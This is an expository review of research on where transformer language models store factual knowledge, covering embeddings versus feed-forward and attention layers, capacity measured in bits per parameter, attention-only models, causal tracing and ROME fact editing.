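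Storing facts in the embeddings can make the model faster, because to process a token it reads only one row of the embedding table but multiplies by all the weights of a feed-forward layer. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this advantage has recently motivated architectures with an embedding table at every layer.

The construction doesn't contradict the lower bound of Nichani and colleagues, which leaves out the embeddings only because they are frozen. In the new construction, the facts determine the embeddings, so the embeddings' bits count towards the total. The answers about one subject take about R log₂ S bits. The subject's embedding has 6R log₂ S entries, each 1 or −1, so it uses about six times as many bits as necessary.

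Storing the facts in the embeddings takes much more capacity when questions chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". To answer a chain of k relations in one go, the subject's embedding would need to contain the answers to all Rᵏ possible chains, which is 65,536 for chains of four with 16 relations. Otherwise the layers have to store the facts, which takes a feed-forward width proportional to S × R. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a storage requirement of this kind is nearly unavoidable. Their lower bound subtracts the bits in the embedding table from the bits that the other weights need. A model can avoid this requirement by writing out the intermediate answers (chain of thought), because each one is a token whose embedding contains the answers for the next step. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and d = 256, models with trained embeddings that wrote out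 these steps were almost always right, even on chains of four with 16 relations. Without the steps, accuracy fell sharply as the chains got longer and the number of relations grew. With frozen embeddings, nearly all models failed, with or without the steps.

### What training finds

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to test whether gradient descent produces anything like the construction. They used 2 to 16 relations and embedding dimensions from 32 to 768. The feed-forward layer had the usual single row of 4d neurons. Attention gave every token the same weight, so it couldn't do the selecting. They then repeated every run with the subjects' input embeddings frozen.

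With trained embeddings, d = 128 was enough for perfect recall at every number of relations. With frozen embeddings, the model needed d = 512 for 16 relations, which gives its feed-forward layer 16 times as many weights.

| With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations | Trained embeddings | Frozen embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested d with perfect recall | 128 | 512 |
| Feed-forward weights | 131,072 | 2,097,152 |
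| Trainable numbers in the subjects' embeddings | 524,288 | 0 |

The 65,536 facts in this table amount to about 690,000 bits. The smaller feed-forward layer would have to store more than five bits per weight to hold them all, but the models of Basareh and colleagues stored about two bits per parameter. The embeddings therefore probably held much of the information. They also held it more compactly than the construction, which would need an embedding dimension of 1,153 for a table this size. Trained embeddings can be more compact because they can contain any numbers, not just 1 and −1, and because the answers don't have to occupy separate blocks.

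The difference between trained and frozen embeddings grows with the number of subjects. With eight relations, Ravfogel and colleagues increased the number of subjects, S, from 128 to 32,768 and searched for the smallest d at which accuracy passed 95%. With trained embeddings, d grew in step with log₂ S, which rises from 7 to 15 over this range. With frozen embeddings, d grew roughly in proportion to S when the feed-forward layer always had 64 neurons, and roughly in proportion to √S when it had 4d neurons.

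One would expect these two rates if the feed-forward weights held the facts. A layer with 64 neurons has 128d weights, so d must grow in proportion to the size of the table. A layer with 4d neurons has 8d² weights, so d only has to grow with the square root of the table's size.

The frozen models differed from the setting of Nichani and colleagues in one respect, because training could still change their output embeddings. Training could have stored some of the facts there, as in the version of the construction without a selector, but the output embeddings probably didn't hold most of them. Their table gets a new row with every additional subject, so d would hardly have had to grow if they had been the main store.

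### Reading and rewriting the subject vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the answers in the trained embeddings. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, using some of the subjects, and tested it on the others. The map was nearly always right in every model large enough to recall the facts. Since the facts were random, a new subject's answer couldn't be inferred from the subjects used for fitting, so the information must have been in the new subject's own embedding. With frozen embeddings, the map did no better than chance.

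Training put facts in the embeddings even when the feed-forward layer had room for them. At d = 512, the feed-forward layer is large enough for a model with frozen embeddings to recall all the facts about 16 relations, yet when a model of this size had trainable embeddings, they contained the answers. The feed-forward layer may have stored some of the same facts as well, which the linear maps could not show because they were applied only to the embeddings.

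A second test checked whether the model used this information. In the earlier example, the researchers made the smallest change to Astrid's vector that would turn her country of birth from Singapore into Malaysia according to the linear map for "born in". They then checked whether the model answered "Malaysia" to "Astrid born in" and kept its answers about her other relations. Both usually happened in models with enough capacity. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried simplified versions of each map with different ranks and reported the best result for each model.

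The third test replaced all the facts at once. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, drew a new random table, and calculated for each subject the shortest vector that would yield the new answers under the linear maps. They replaced the old subject embeddings with these vectors and did no further training. The model answered questions about the new table with what they call "substantial accuracy", although its feed-forward layer had never been trained on these facts. If the layer had worked as a lookup table for the old facts, accuracy would have stayed at chance, about one in 4,096.

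The calculation failed for models trained with frozen embeddings. Their linear maps had found no usable information, so the new vectors were practically random and accuracy was near chance. When the researchers instead trained these models' subject embeddings on the new table, accuracy became high in some settings. A feed-forward layer that has learned one table can therefore work for another if the embeddings can adapt to it.

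In Dugan and colleagues' swap test, a new feed-forward layer gave the model new facts without any change to the embeddings. The test described here kept the feed-forward layer and changed the facts by replacing the embeddings. A one-layer transformer can store facts in either place, depending largely on which parts the researchers train.

### Errors when the vectors are too small

When d is too small, the answers in a subject's vector have to share dimensions and interfere with one another. If the construction describes trained models correctly, a trained model with too small a d should confuse different facts about the same subject. For example, it would tend to name the country where Astrid lives when asked where she was born.

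Ravfogel and colleagues trained models that were too small to store all the facts for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, and classified every error. With trained embeddings and d between 24 and 48, 78–84% of the wrong answers were correct for the same subject but a different relation. If wrong answers were chosen at random, this would be true of 0.37% of them. The next table compares models with trained and frozen embeddings that had about the same accuracy.

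| Embeddings | d | Accuracy | Share of errors that answer another relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

At d = 48, the model with trained embeddings gave the right answer an average probability of 36% and the same subject's other 15 answers a combined 34%. When it was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

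The researchers conclude that the pattern of errors can distinguish the two kinds of storage. This works only when the models compared are equally accurate, because models with frozen embeddings also made this error far more often than chance. The share also varied with model size, and was only 41% in the smallest model with trained embeddings (d = 16).

They also see a resemblance to the false statements of large language models, which might confuse one capital city with another. But that error has the right relation and the wrong subject, and only about 3% of the toy models' errors gave the answer for a subject with a similar embedding. The toy task also made relations unusually easy to confuse, since any answer could belong to any relation. With real facts, the relation alone can rule out some answers, such as "euro" for the capital of France.

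### Answers in the subject vectors of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same structure in five pretrained language models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had another language model, Claude, compile facts covering 42 relations and 4,610 subjects, which were people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. At every layer, they took the vector at the last token of the subject's name and fitted a linear map for each relation from this vector to the output embedding of the answer's first token. They fitted the maps on 80% of the subjects and tested them on the rest.

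They scored each map by ranking every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the map's output, then averaging the inverse of the right answer's rank. A score of 1 means the right answer always came first, and an answer in second place counts as 0.5. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. For people, the score was only 0.44 when the map took the token's embedding, before the first layer, as input.

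The result also held on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts in the Wikidata database. For facts that the models knew, the maps put the right answer first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy depended heavily on the relation, at about 85% for languages spoken but only 30–40% for places of birth.

Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50–80% of the way through the network. But only four of their 25 combinations of model and category have their best layer in this range, while eleven have it at the very end and five have it 25–40% of the way through. Since the scores level off in the upper layers, small differences can decide which layer scores highest. On T-REx, the combined score peaked at about 75% of the depth in all three models tested.

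This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the toy models because the researchers only read the vectors in the pretrained models, whereas in the toy models they changed the vectors and saw the answers change. A linear map can find information that the model never uses to answer the question. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work establishes only a correlation.

Real facts also follow patterns, so a map can sometimes predict the answer correctly for a subject it was not fitted on. Many surnames are much more common in one country than in others, so a map could be fitted to predict a person's country of birth or language from the name. This could explain much of the score before the first layer, where the vector represents only the last piece of the name. The toy experiments used random facts, which have no such patterns to exploit.

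Ravfogel and colleagues studied a case between the toy models and the pretrained ones. They trained a one-layer language model with 7.3 million parameters on about 184,000 sentences stating facts they had compiled, and it learned 99.4% of the facts in a sample. Linear maps recovered the right answer from the subjects' embeddings 71% of the time, but from the vectors after the layer only 52% of the time. According to the researchers, accuracy drops because the model has to predict the next word after a subject's name, and that word is rarely the answer, so the layer doesn't need to preserve the answer there.

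In this model each word was a token, so many names consisted of several tokens. In a similar experiment, every subject and every answer had its own single token, and the maps were right more than 97% of the time. They couldn't have relied on patterns in names, because each name was one token whose embedding started out random. Embeddings can therefore hold facts about real subjects too, at least in a one-layer model with a separate embedding for each subject.

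Large language models usually don't have one embedding per subject. "Eiffel Tower" takes several tokens, most of which also occur in other names. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the vector at the last subject token could serve the same role as the embedding. Earlier layers would combine the pieces of the name and add the answers to the residual stream, and a later layer would only have to select one. This fits the rise in the scores through the middle layers, and other researchers have found that pretrained models build up information about a subject at this position.

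However, an embedding is a permanent set of parameters in the model, while a vector in the residual stream exists only while the model processes the prompt. If the vector contains answers that the tokens' embeddings did not, the weights of the earlier attention and feed-forward layers must have supplied them. Finding a selector in the later layers would therefore not show which of the earlier weights store the facts.

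## Language models trained with a component removed or frozen

Disabling layers in a trained model shows which ones it relies on. If researchers remove the layers before training, the model can store its facts elsewhere, so the experiment only tests whether the model needs that kind of layer to learn them. In the toy models of Nichani and colleagues, extra attention weights made up for missing feed-forward weights. Other researchers have run similar tests on models that learn from whole texts.

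### What to hold equal

The feed-forward layers of a standard transformer contain about two thirds of its weights outside the embeddings, so a model without them may do worse only because it is smaller. *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026), a study of models that locate described objects in images, controls for this with an extra model. Deleting four feed-forward layers reduces the original model from 4.74 to 2.64 million parameters. The extra model also has no feed-forward layers but has twice as many attention layers, for a total of 4.75 million parameters. If it recovers the lost accuracy, the smaller model probably just lacked capacity; otherwise, the feed-forward computation itself probably matters.

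However, the extra model is also deeper and needs more computation. No single comparison can equalise parameters, computation and depth, so Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) made a separate comparison for each in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*. They work at Cactus Compute, which develops small models for phones and other devices. They compared an attention-only language model with 20 layers and an embedding dimension of 512 against three standard models, all trained on 105 billion tokens.

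| Model | Layers | Parameters | Billion operations per token | Lead over the attention-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 20 | 24 million | 0.40 | |
| Standard, equal depth | 20 | 87 million | 0.72 | 0.470 nats |
| Standard, equal computation | 9 | 43 million | 0.39 | 0.263 nats |
| Standard, equal parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.20 | about 0.006 nats |

A nat is a unit of loss. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the figures are averages over many tokens. A model with a loss one nat lower than another's typically gives the right token e, or about 2.7, times as much probability. A difference of 0.47 nats corresponds to 1.6 times as much, 0.26 nats to 1.3 times, and 0.006 nats to about half a percent more.

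Ndubuaku and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, because the best rates differed by a factor of two. They trained three pairs of models, each with a standard model and an attention-only model of equal parameter count. In two pairs, the gaps in loss were almost identical, at 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats. In the third, the standard model became unstable near the end of training and finished with a higher loss than the attention-only model. The gap shrank with longer training, from 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens to 0.019 after 30 billion. It stayed near 0.02 nats across a series of models with 16 to 57 million non-embedding parameters, each trained on 31.5 billion tokens.

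With the total number of parameters held equal, attention weights can replace feed-forward weights with little loss in performance. But the attention-only model had five times as many layers as the standard model and used twice the computation per token. With equal computation, the standard model was clearly better because it could have more parameters.

### Where the remaining gap lies

The models were trained on SYNTH, a synthetic corpus in which each document consists of a question, a written-out chain of reasoning and an answer. Ndubuaku and colleagues measured the gap between models with equal parameter counts separately for each part. After 31 billion tokens, the attention-only model was behind by 0.052 nats on the questions, 0.008 on the reasoning and 0.011 on the answers. After 105 billion, it was slightly ahead on the reasoning and answers but still behind by 0.038 nats on the questions.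 The overall gap was small because questions made up only 6% of the tokens.

The researchers had wrongly predicted that the gap would be largest on answers to memorisation exercises. By the end of training, the attention-only model was ahead even on those answers. Both models had been trained on nearly all the documents in this comparison, so this suggests that attention can memorise such answers about as well as feed-forward layers can.

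Ndubuaku and colleagues then revised their explanation, proposing that feed-forward layers help most where the preceding text offers few clues and the model has to rely on its weights. Ordinary web text contains many such places. Before training a new pair of models on educational web pages, they predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats. The measured gap was 0.040, about twice the gap on SYNTH after a similar amount of training.

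The successful prediction supports the view that context matters, but predicting a token with little context doesn't necessarily require a stored fact. The first words of a question, for example, depend largely on common phrases and on what people tend to ask. The weakness could also come from limited computation rather than limited storage. Ndubuaku and colleagues prove that when an attention-only model has just one token to read, it computes a linear map that depends on the token only through one scaling factor per layer. A feed-forward layer can compute a much wider range of functions from a single token. Limited storage and limited computation both predict a larger gap on web text, so the test can't distinguish between them.

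The benchmark results are also mixed. On SciQ, which asks science questions and supplies a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model scored 74% and the standard model of equal size scored 66%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the attention-only model scored 11% and the standard model 13%. The researchers treat LAMBADA as a test of recall for models trained on SYNTH. But the standard model with 87 million parameters also scored only 11%, and among models trained on web text, the attention-only model scored higher.

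Ndubuaku and colleagues also tracked each matrix's stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which it acts strongly. In both architectures, the stable rank of the query-key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. The matrices that write to the residual stream kept gaining rank until the learning rate began to fall. These were the feed-forward output matrix in standard models and the attention output matrix, W_O, in attention-only models. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that storage moves to W_O when there are no feed-forward layers. This is plausible, but stable rank doesn't measure a matrix's contents, so it can't identify any fact stored there.

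The study also does not measure how many facts a model recalls. All the models were small and scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The trainable embeddings made up about a third of the attention-only model's parameters and may have stored some of the facts it learned.

Cactus Compute also had an interest in the outcome, since Ndubuaku's *Needle* had already presented an attention-only model for operating software tools and called feed-forward parameters wasted at that size. Its successor, *Needle 2*, again has a light feed-forward layer, along with a memory that looks up learned vectors by the last few tokens. This memory could help with short contexts, where the attention-only models had been weakest.

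### Counting facts with and without feed-forward layers

In an earlier study, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did count facts. They generated short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, along with the employer's city. Because the attributes were random, a model could reliably predict them only by storing them. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 to 500 million parameters on these biographies, then calculated how much information each model must hold to predict the names and attributes as well as it did.

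For N people and a model with P parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

N · [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P,

where N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses in nats on a person's name and attributes. If the model knows every attribute, p₂ is 0 and the second term is log₂ S₀, or 47.6 bits per person. Even a perfect model can't tell which person the next biography will describe, so the lowest possible p₁ is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is then log₂(N₀/N), which is 7.3 bits for a million people and 160 million possible names. All the facts about a million people therefore come to about 55 million bits.

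When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the models stored a peak of about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth and width, and none exceeded 2.3. Models with only one layer did slightly worse. With 100 exposures per fact, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half, so they had not just memorised sentences. Accuracy fell modestly, and only in models at the limit of their capacity.

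Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models whose feed-forward layers had a quarter of the usual width, and models without any.

| Architecture | Attention weights per layer | Feed-forward weights per layer | Bits per parameter, 1,000 exposures | Bits per parameter, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4d² | 8d² | about 2 | about 1 |
| Quarter-width feed-forward layers | 4d² | 2d² | about 2 | about 1 |
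| No feed-forward layers | 4d² | 0 | about 2 | lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |

The ratios are based only on the parameters that remain. GPT-2 small has about 88 million parameters, excluding the embeddings of tokens that never appear in the biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold about 176 million bits. Without its feed-forward layers, it has about 31 million parameters and can hold about 62 million bits. Removing these layers reduces the capacity by nearly two thirds, unless extra attention layers replace the lost parameters.

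In the models without feed-forward layers, the attention weights must have held most of the facts. The toy models of Basareh and colleagues could store a large table in their embeddings because every subject had its own embedding. The biographies use only 3,275 different tokens, and the pieces of one person's name also occur in other names, so no person has their own embedding. In the reduced version of GPT-2 small, the embeddings make up about 2.5 million of the 31 million parameters, far too few to hold 62 million bits at any plausible rate.

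The drop at 100 exposures is unlikely to come from poor tuning, since Allen-Zhu and Li tried three learning rates for the models without feed-forward layers and reported the best result. At 1,000 exposures the difference disappeared, so these models learned more slowly but could eventually store as much. This agrees with the shrinking gap that Ndubuaku and colleagues later found.

The type of feed-forward layer also affected how fast models learned. At 100 exposures, models with plain layers stored up to 1.3 times as much as models with gated ones. Ndubuaku and colleagues used gated layers in their standard models, so plain layers might have produced a larger gap, at least after short training.

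### Later estimates of capacity

Later estimates are higher, mainly because they count more kinds of information. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens. The models memorised more as the amount of data increased, levelling off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision stored no additional data.

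*Linger and Lose* (2026) applies both kinds of measure to the same models, which were trained on biographies. One measure counts only six attributes of each person. The other, modelled on that of Morris and colleagues, compares how well a model predicts the biographies it was trained on with how well it predicts biographies of people not in that data, so it also counts anything else the model has memorized about particular people. For ordinary 16-bit models, the second measure gave 1.55 to 2.13 times as many bits as the first, which is enough to explain most of the difference between 2 and 3.6.

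Neither of these later studies removed feed-forward layers, so the evidence that attention-only models reach the same capacity still comes from the biographies.

### Freezing parts of the model at random values

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze components instead of removing them in three versions of a Llama-style transformer. In one, they froze the feed-forward layers. In another, they froze the query-key matrices but still trained the value matrices. Attention could still respond to the text because its scores also depend on the vectors it reads. In the third, called MixiT, each layer mixed the positions in fixed random proportions regardless of the text.

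On tasks that require reading from the prompt, only MixiT failed badly. In one task, the model sees up to 30 pairs of tokens and must then give the partner of one of them. The standard model and the one with frozen feed-forward layers got every answer right, and the model with frozen query-key matrices scored 97%, but MixiT scored only 11%. The model with frozen query-key matrices also came close to the standard model at predicting educational web text, with a loss of 3.16 against 3.05. MixiT's loss was 4.08.

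The memorisation test came from *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024). Its 262,144 keys are pairs of numbers between 1 and 512, each with a random number as its answer. The task resembles a table of facts with 512 subjects, 512 relations and one shared set of answers. The last column of the next table gives the accuracy expected if every trainable parameter stored as much as one in the standard model does.

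| Version | Trainable parameters | Accuracy | Bits per trainable parameter | Accuracy expected from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 | 50% |
| Frozen query-key matrices | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 | 92% |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 | 92% |

Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced accuracy the most, even after accounting for the number of parameters left untrained. Dong and colleagues conclude that these layers do most of the memorising. They infer that attention also contributes, because freezing the query-key matrices reduced accuracy by more than the loss of trainable parameters would explain.

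The "random attention" results are weaker evidence about whether attention stores facts than the name suggests, because training could still change the value matrices in every version, and those matrices hold the answers in the attention-only constructions. MixiT is the exception in practice, because attention with fixed proportions can't store an arbitrary table by itself, as the example of Astrid and Diana showed. Its feed-forward layers must therefore have combined the two numbers, and it still got 67% of the answers right.

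Freezing the feed-forward layers is also a harsher test of attention than removing them would be, because the frozen layers keep adding the results of random computations to the residual stream and the rest of the model has to compensate. Dong and colleagues didn't add attention weights to replace the frozen feed-forward weights, either. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no random layers, and after enough training their attention weights stored as much per parameter as a standard model's.

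A component frozen after pretraining keeps what it has already learned from other text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which a pretrained model with 160 million parameters had to memorise passages that recurred once in every 10,000 training examples. With its attention heads frozen, the model memorised about 40 tokens of a passage on average, some 80% of what it memorised with all its weights trainable. The attention learned in pretraining was therefore nearly good enough for learning new passages. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for this, but they had about twice as many weights as attention, so part of their advantage may come from size.

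### Does only the number of parameters matter?

The biographies are the best evidence that capacity depends on the total number of parameters and not on where they are. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for any token. A model with 32 experts per layer used about 9% of its parameters at a time, but when trained with 1,000 exposures, its capacity per parameter was lower than that of a model with ordinary feed-forward layers by a factor of only 1.3.

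Large pretrained models seem to follow the same rule. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked open-weight models questions about facts of varying obscurity. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number used per token explained only 41%. But nearly all the additional parameters in such models are in feed-forward layers, so this doesn't test whether attention weights would have stored the facts equally well.

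Some models store far less than 2 bits per parameter. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports that a model stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter when only its embeddings were trained, compared with 2.9 when everything was trained. The training data also affect how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 20 times less about people who appeared 100 times in training when seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies of other people, each too rare to learn. Two bits per parameter is therefore an upper limit that models approach under favourable conditions, and parameters in different places may approach it at different speeds.

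The placement of feed-forward layers somewhat affects general performance. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed these layers from part of the network and widened the others to keep the total size constant. Models with all their feed-forward weights in 10–30% of the layers did worse on nearly every test. Spreading the weights over the middle 70% of the layers worked better than the standard design. Results on factual questions were less consistent. In a 40-layer model, concentrating the weights in a few layers sometimes improved the answers.

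If capacity does depend only on the total number of parameters, that limits where a full model can keep its facts. If attention stored nothing, a standard model at 2 bits per parameter would need 3 bits in each feed-forward weight, since these make up two thirds of the layers' weights (ignoring the embeddings). That may be possible. In the models with quarter-width feed-forward layers, feed-forward weights make up only a third, so each would need 6 bits. That is three times the highest average any architecture reached, so attention very likely held much of the information in those models.

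A model below its storage capacity could store its facts in either the attention or the feed-forward layers. Models without feed-forward layers learned more slowly, but quarter-width feed-forward layers restored the normal speed, even though attention then had two thirds of the layers' weights. The slower learning therefore may not mean that training fills the feed-forward weights first. A small feed-forward layer may instead help attention learn facts, perhaps by combining the parts of a name into a vector that later attention layers can look up.

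## Evidence that feed-forward layers in pretrained models hold facts

An ordinary pretrained model has both attention and feed-forward layers and could store its facts in either. To find out which it uses, researchers interfere with the model while it answers a question. The most influential experiments point to the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name. They show fairly clearly that recall depends on these layers, but it is harder to establish whether the layers' weights contain the facts.

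### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing. This method runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about and usually gets the answer wrong.
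3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one state, at one position and layer, to its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The effect of a state is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Hase and colleagues report that the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 for a similar prompt about the Space Needle.

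Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls 1,000 facts. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered nearly half of that loss.

| Restored at the last subject token | Average effect, in percentage points |
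|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Feed-forward outputs, at their peak | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | 1.6 |

Attention had a larger effect at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. When tracing feed-forward or attention outputs, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a single layer.

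In a second test, the researchers checked whether the restored information had to pass through feed-forward layers. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held all feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer then had hardly any effect, while restoring a higher layer was still effective. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such difference. The feed-forward layers in between therefore turn an early description of the subject into information that the rest of the model depends on.

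Meng and colleagues propose that middle feed-forward layers store facts. In their hypothesis, each of these layers receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds stored properties of that subject, and attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt.

Tracing alone can't confirm this. "Space Needle" takes several tokens, and the feed-forward layers might only combine them into a vector that identifies the tower, while a later component looks up the city. The noise destroys the subject's identity as well as any facts about it, so restoring either could bring back the right answer.

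### Editing a single fact

To test the hypothesis on the weights themselves, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. They treat the layer's second matrix as an associative memory, W. Its input is the list of activations of the layer's m neurons, and its output is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

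1. It finds the key k, the neurons' activations at the last subject token. To make the key independent of the surrounding text, it averages them over 50 short random openings followed by "Space Needle".
2. It searches for a value v, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that position. The search also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower doesn't turn into something else.
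3. It changes the matrix so that k returns v:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C is the sum of the outer products of many other keys with themselves, estimated from Wikipedia text. It reduces the edit's effect along directions that other subjects use. Suppose the only two keys are the earlier vectors for France, (1, 0), and Japan, (0.6, 0.8). Without C, the edit would add an outer product with France's own vector, and Japan would receive 0.6 of the change because the dot product of the two vectors is 0.6. With C, the edit uses the vector (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with France and 0 with Japan, so Japan's output stays the same. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so the formula can only minimise the total squared change to the other keys' outputs.

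On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well, at 99.6%. On a harder set of deliberately false facts, ROME's edits carried over to rephrasings and left answers about other subjects largely unchanged, while the earlier methods achieved only one or the other.

These results show that writing one vector at the subject's last token is enough to change the model's output about the subject in many contexts. However, Hase and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J don't work best where tracing locates the fact, which makes these results weaker evidence for the storage hypothesis. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. Many facts had their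 strongest tracing effects well outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, yet edits within that range still changed them.

Part of the explanation is that ROME nearly always works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried methods with less uniform results, and changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or restoring the answer the model had given to the corrupted prompt. Tracing effects never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in success. The relationship was strongest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite the noise, the editing task most like tracing.

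Tracing shows which vectors carry information about the answer during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they note that it did identify a useful position, since ROME works better at the last subject token than at other tokens. Their result leaves the tracing evidence intact but removes most of the support that successful edits seemed to give it.

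### From the subject to the answer

If the feed-forward layers only identified the subject, the vector at the last subject token wouldn't need to contain anything else about it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, looked at what this vector contains and followed the information from there to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts for GPT-2 XL and another 1,200 for GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". They describe recall in three steps:

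1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at the last subject token with information about the subject.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the answer from the subject's vector.

To study the first step, the researchers passed the subject's vector at each layer through the model's output step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the 50 highest-scoring tokens in an upper layer of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For each subject, they then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far more than at other positions in the prompt.

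The embeddings accounted for only a small part of this. The average of the embeddings in a subject's name had a share of about 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. Even the best single token in each name averaged 19% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J.

The researchers then set the feed-forward or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and measured the share again at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early feed-forward outputs reduced the share by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This is better evidence for storage than causal tracing because the experiment measures specific words associated with the subject, not just the final answer.

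This result still doesn't prove that the removed layers contained all the facts, because a later layer can't add facts about Iron Man if the early layers haven't recognised the name. The first layer also does a lot of general processing. In a separate test, the researchers gave later attention layers early versions of the vectors for the words outside the subject's name. Attention produced the answer for 5% of prompts when given the raw embeddings and for 59% when given the vectors after one layer. Those words contain nothing specific to the subject, so the first layer can't have improved their vectors by adding facts about it.

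To study the second and third steps, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to certain words, over nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. This order held whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first.

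The researchers also looked for extraction, which occurs when an attention layer's output at the last position gives the model's final answer a higher score than any other token. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. They repeated the measurement while restricting the information available to the last position.

| What the last position could attend to | Prompts with an extraction by attention |
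|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% |
| Only the subject's tokens | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject's tokens | 30.2% |

The last subject token and the last position together are enough for about two thirds of the extractions. When the subject is blocked, 30.2% of extractions remain, possibly because information from the subject's vector can still pass through the words after it. Some answers may also be easy to guess from the relation.

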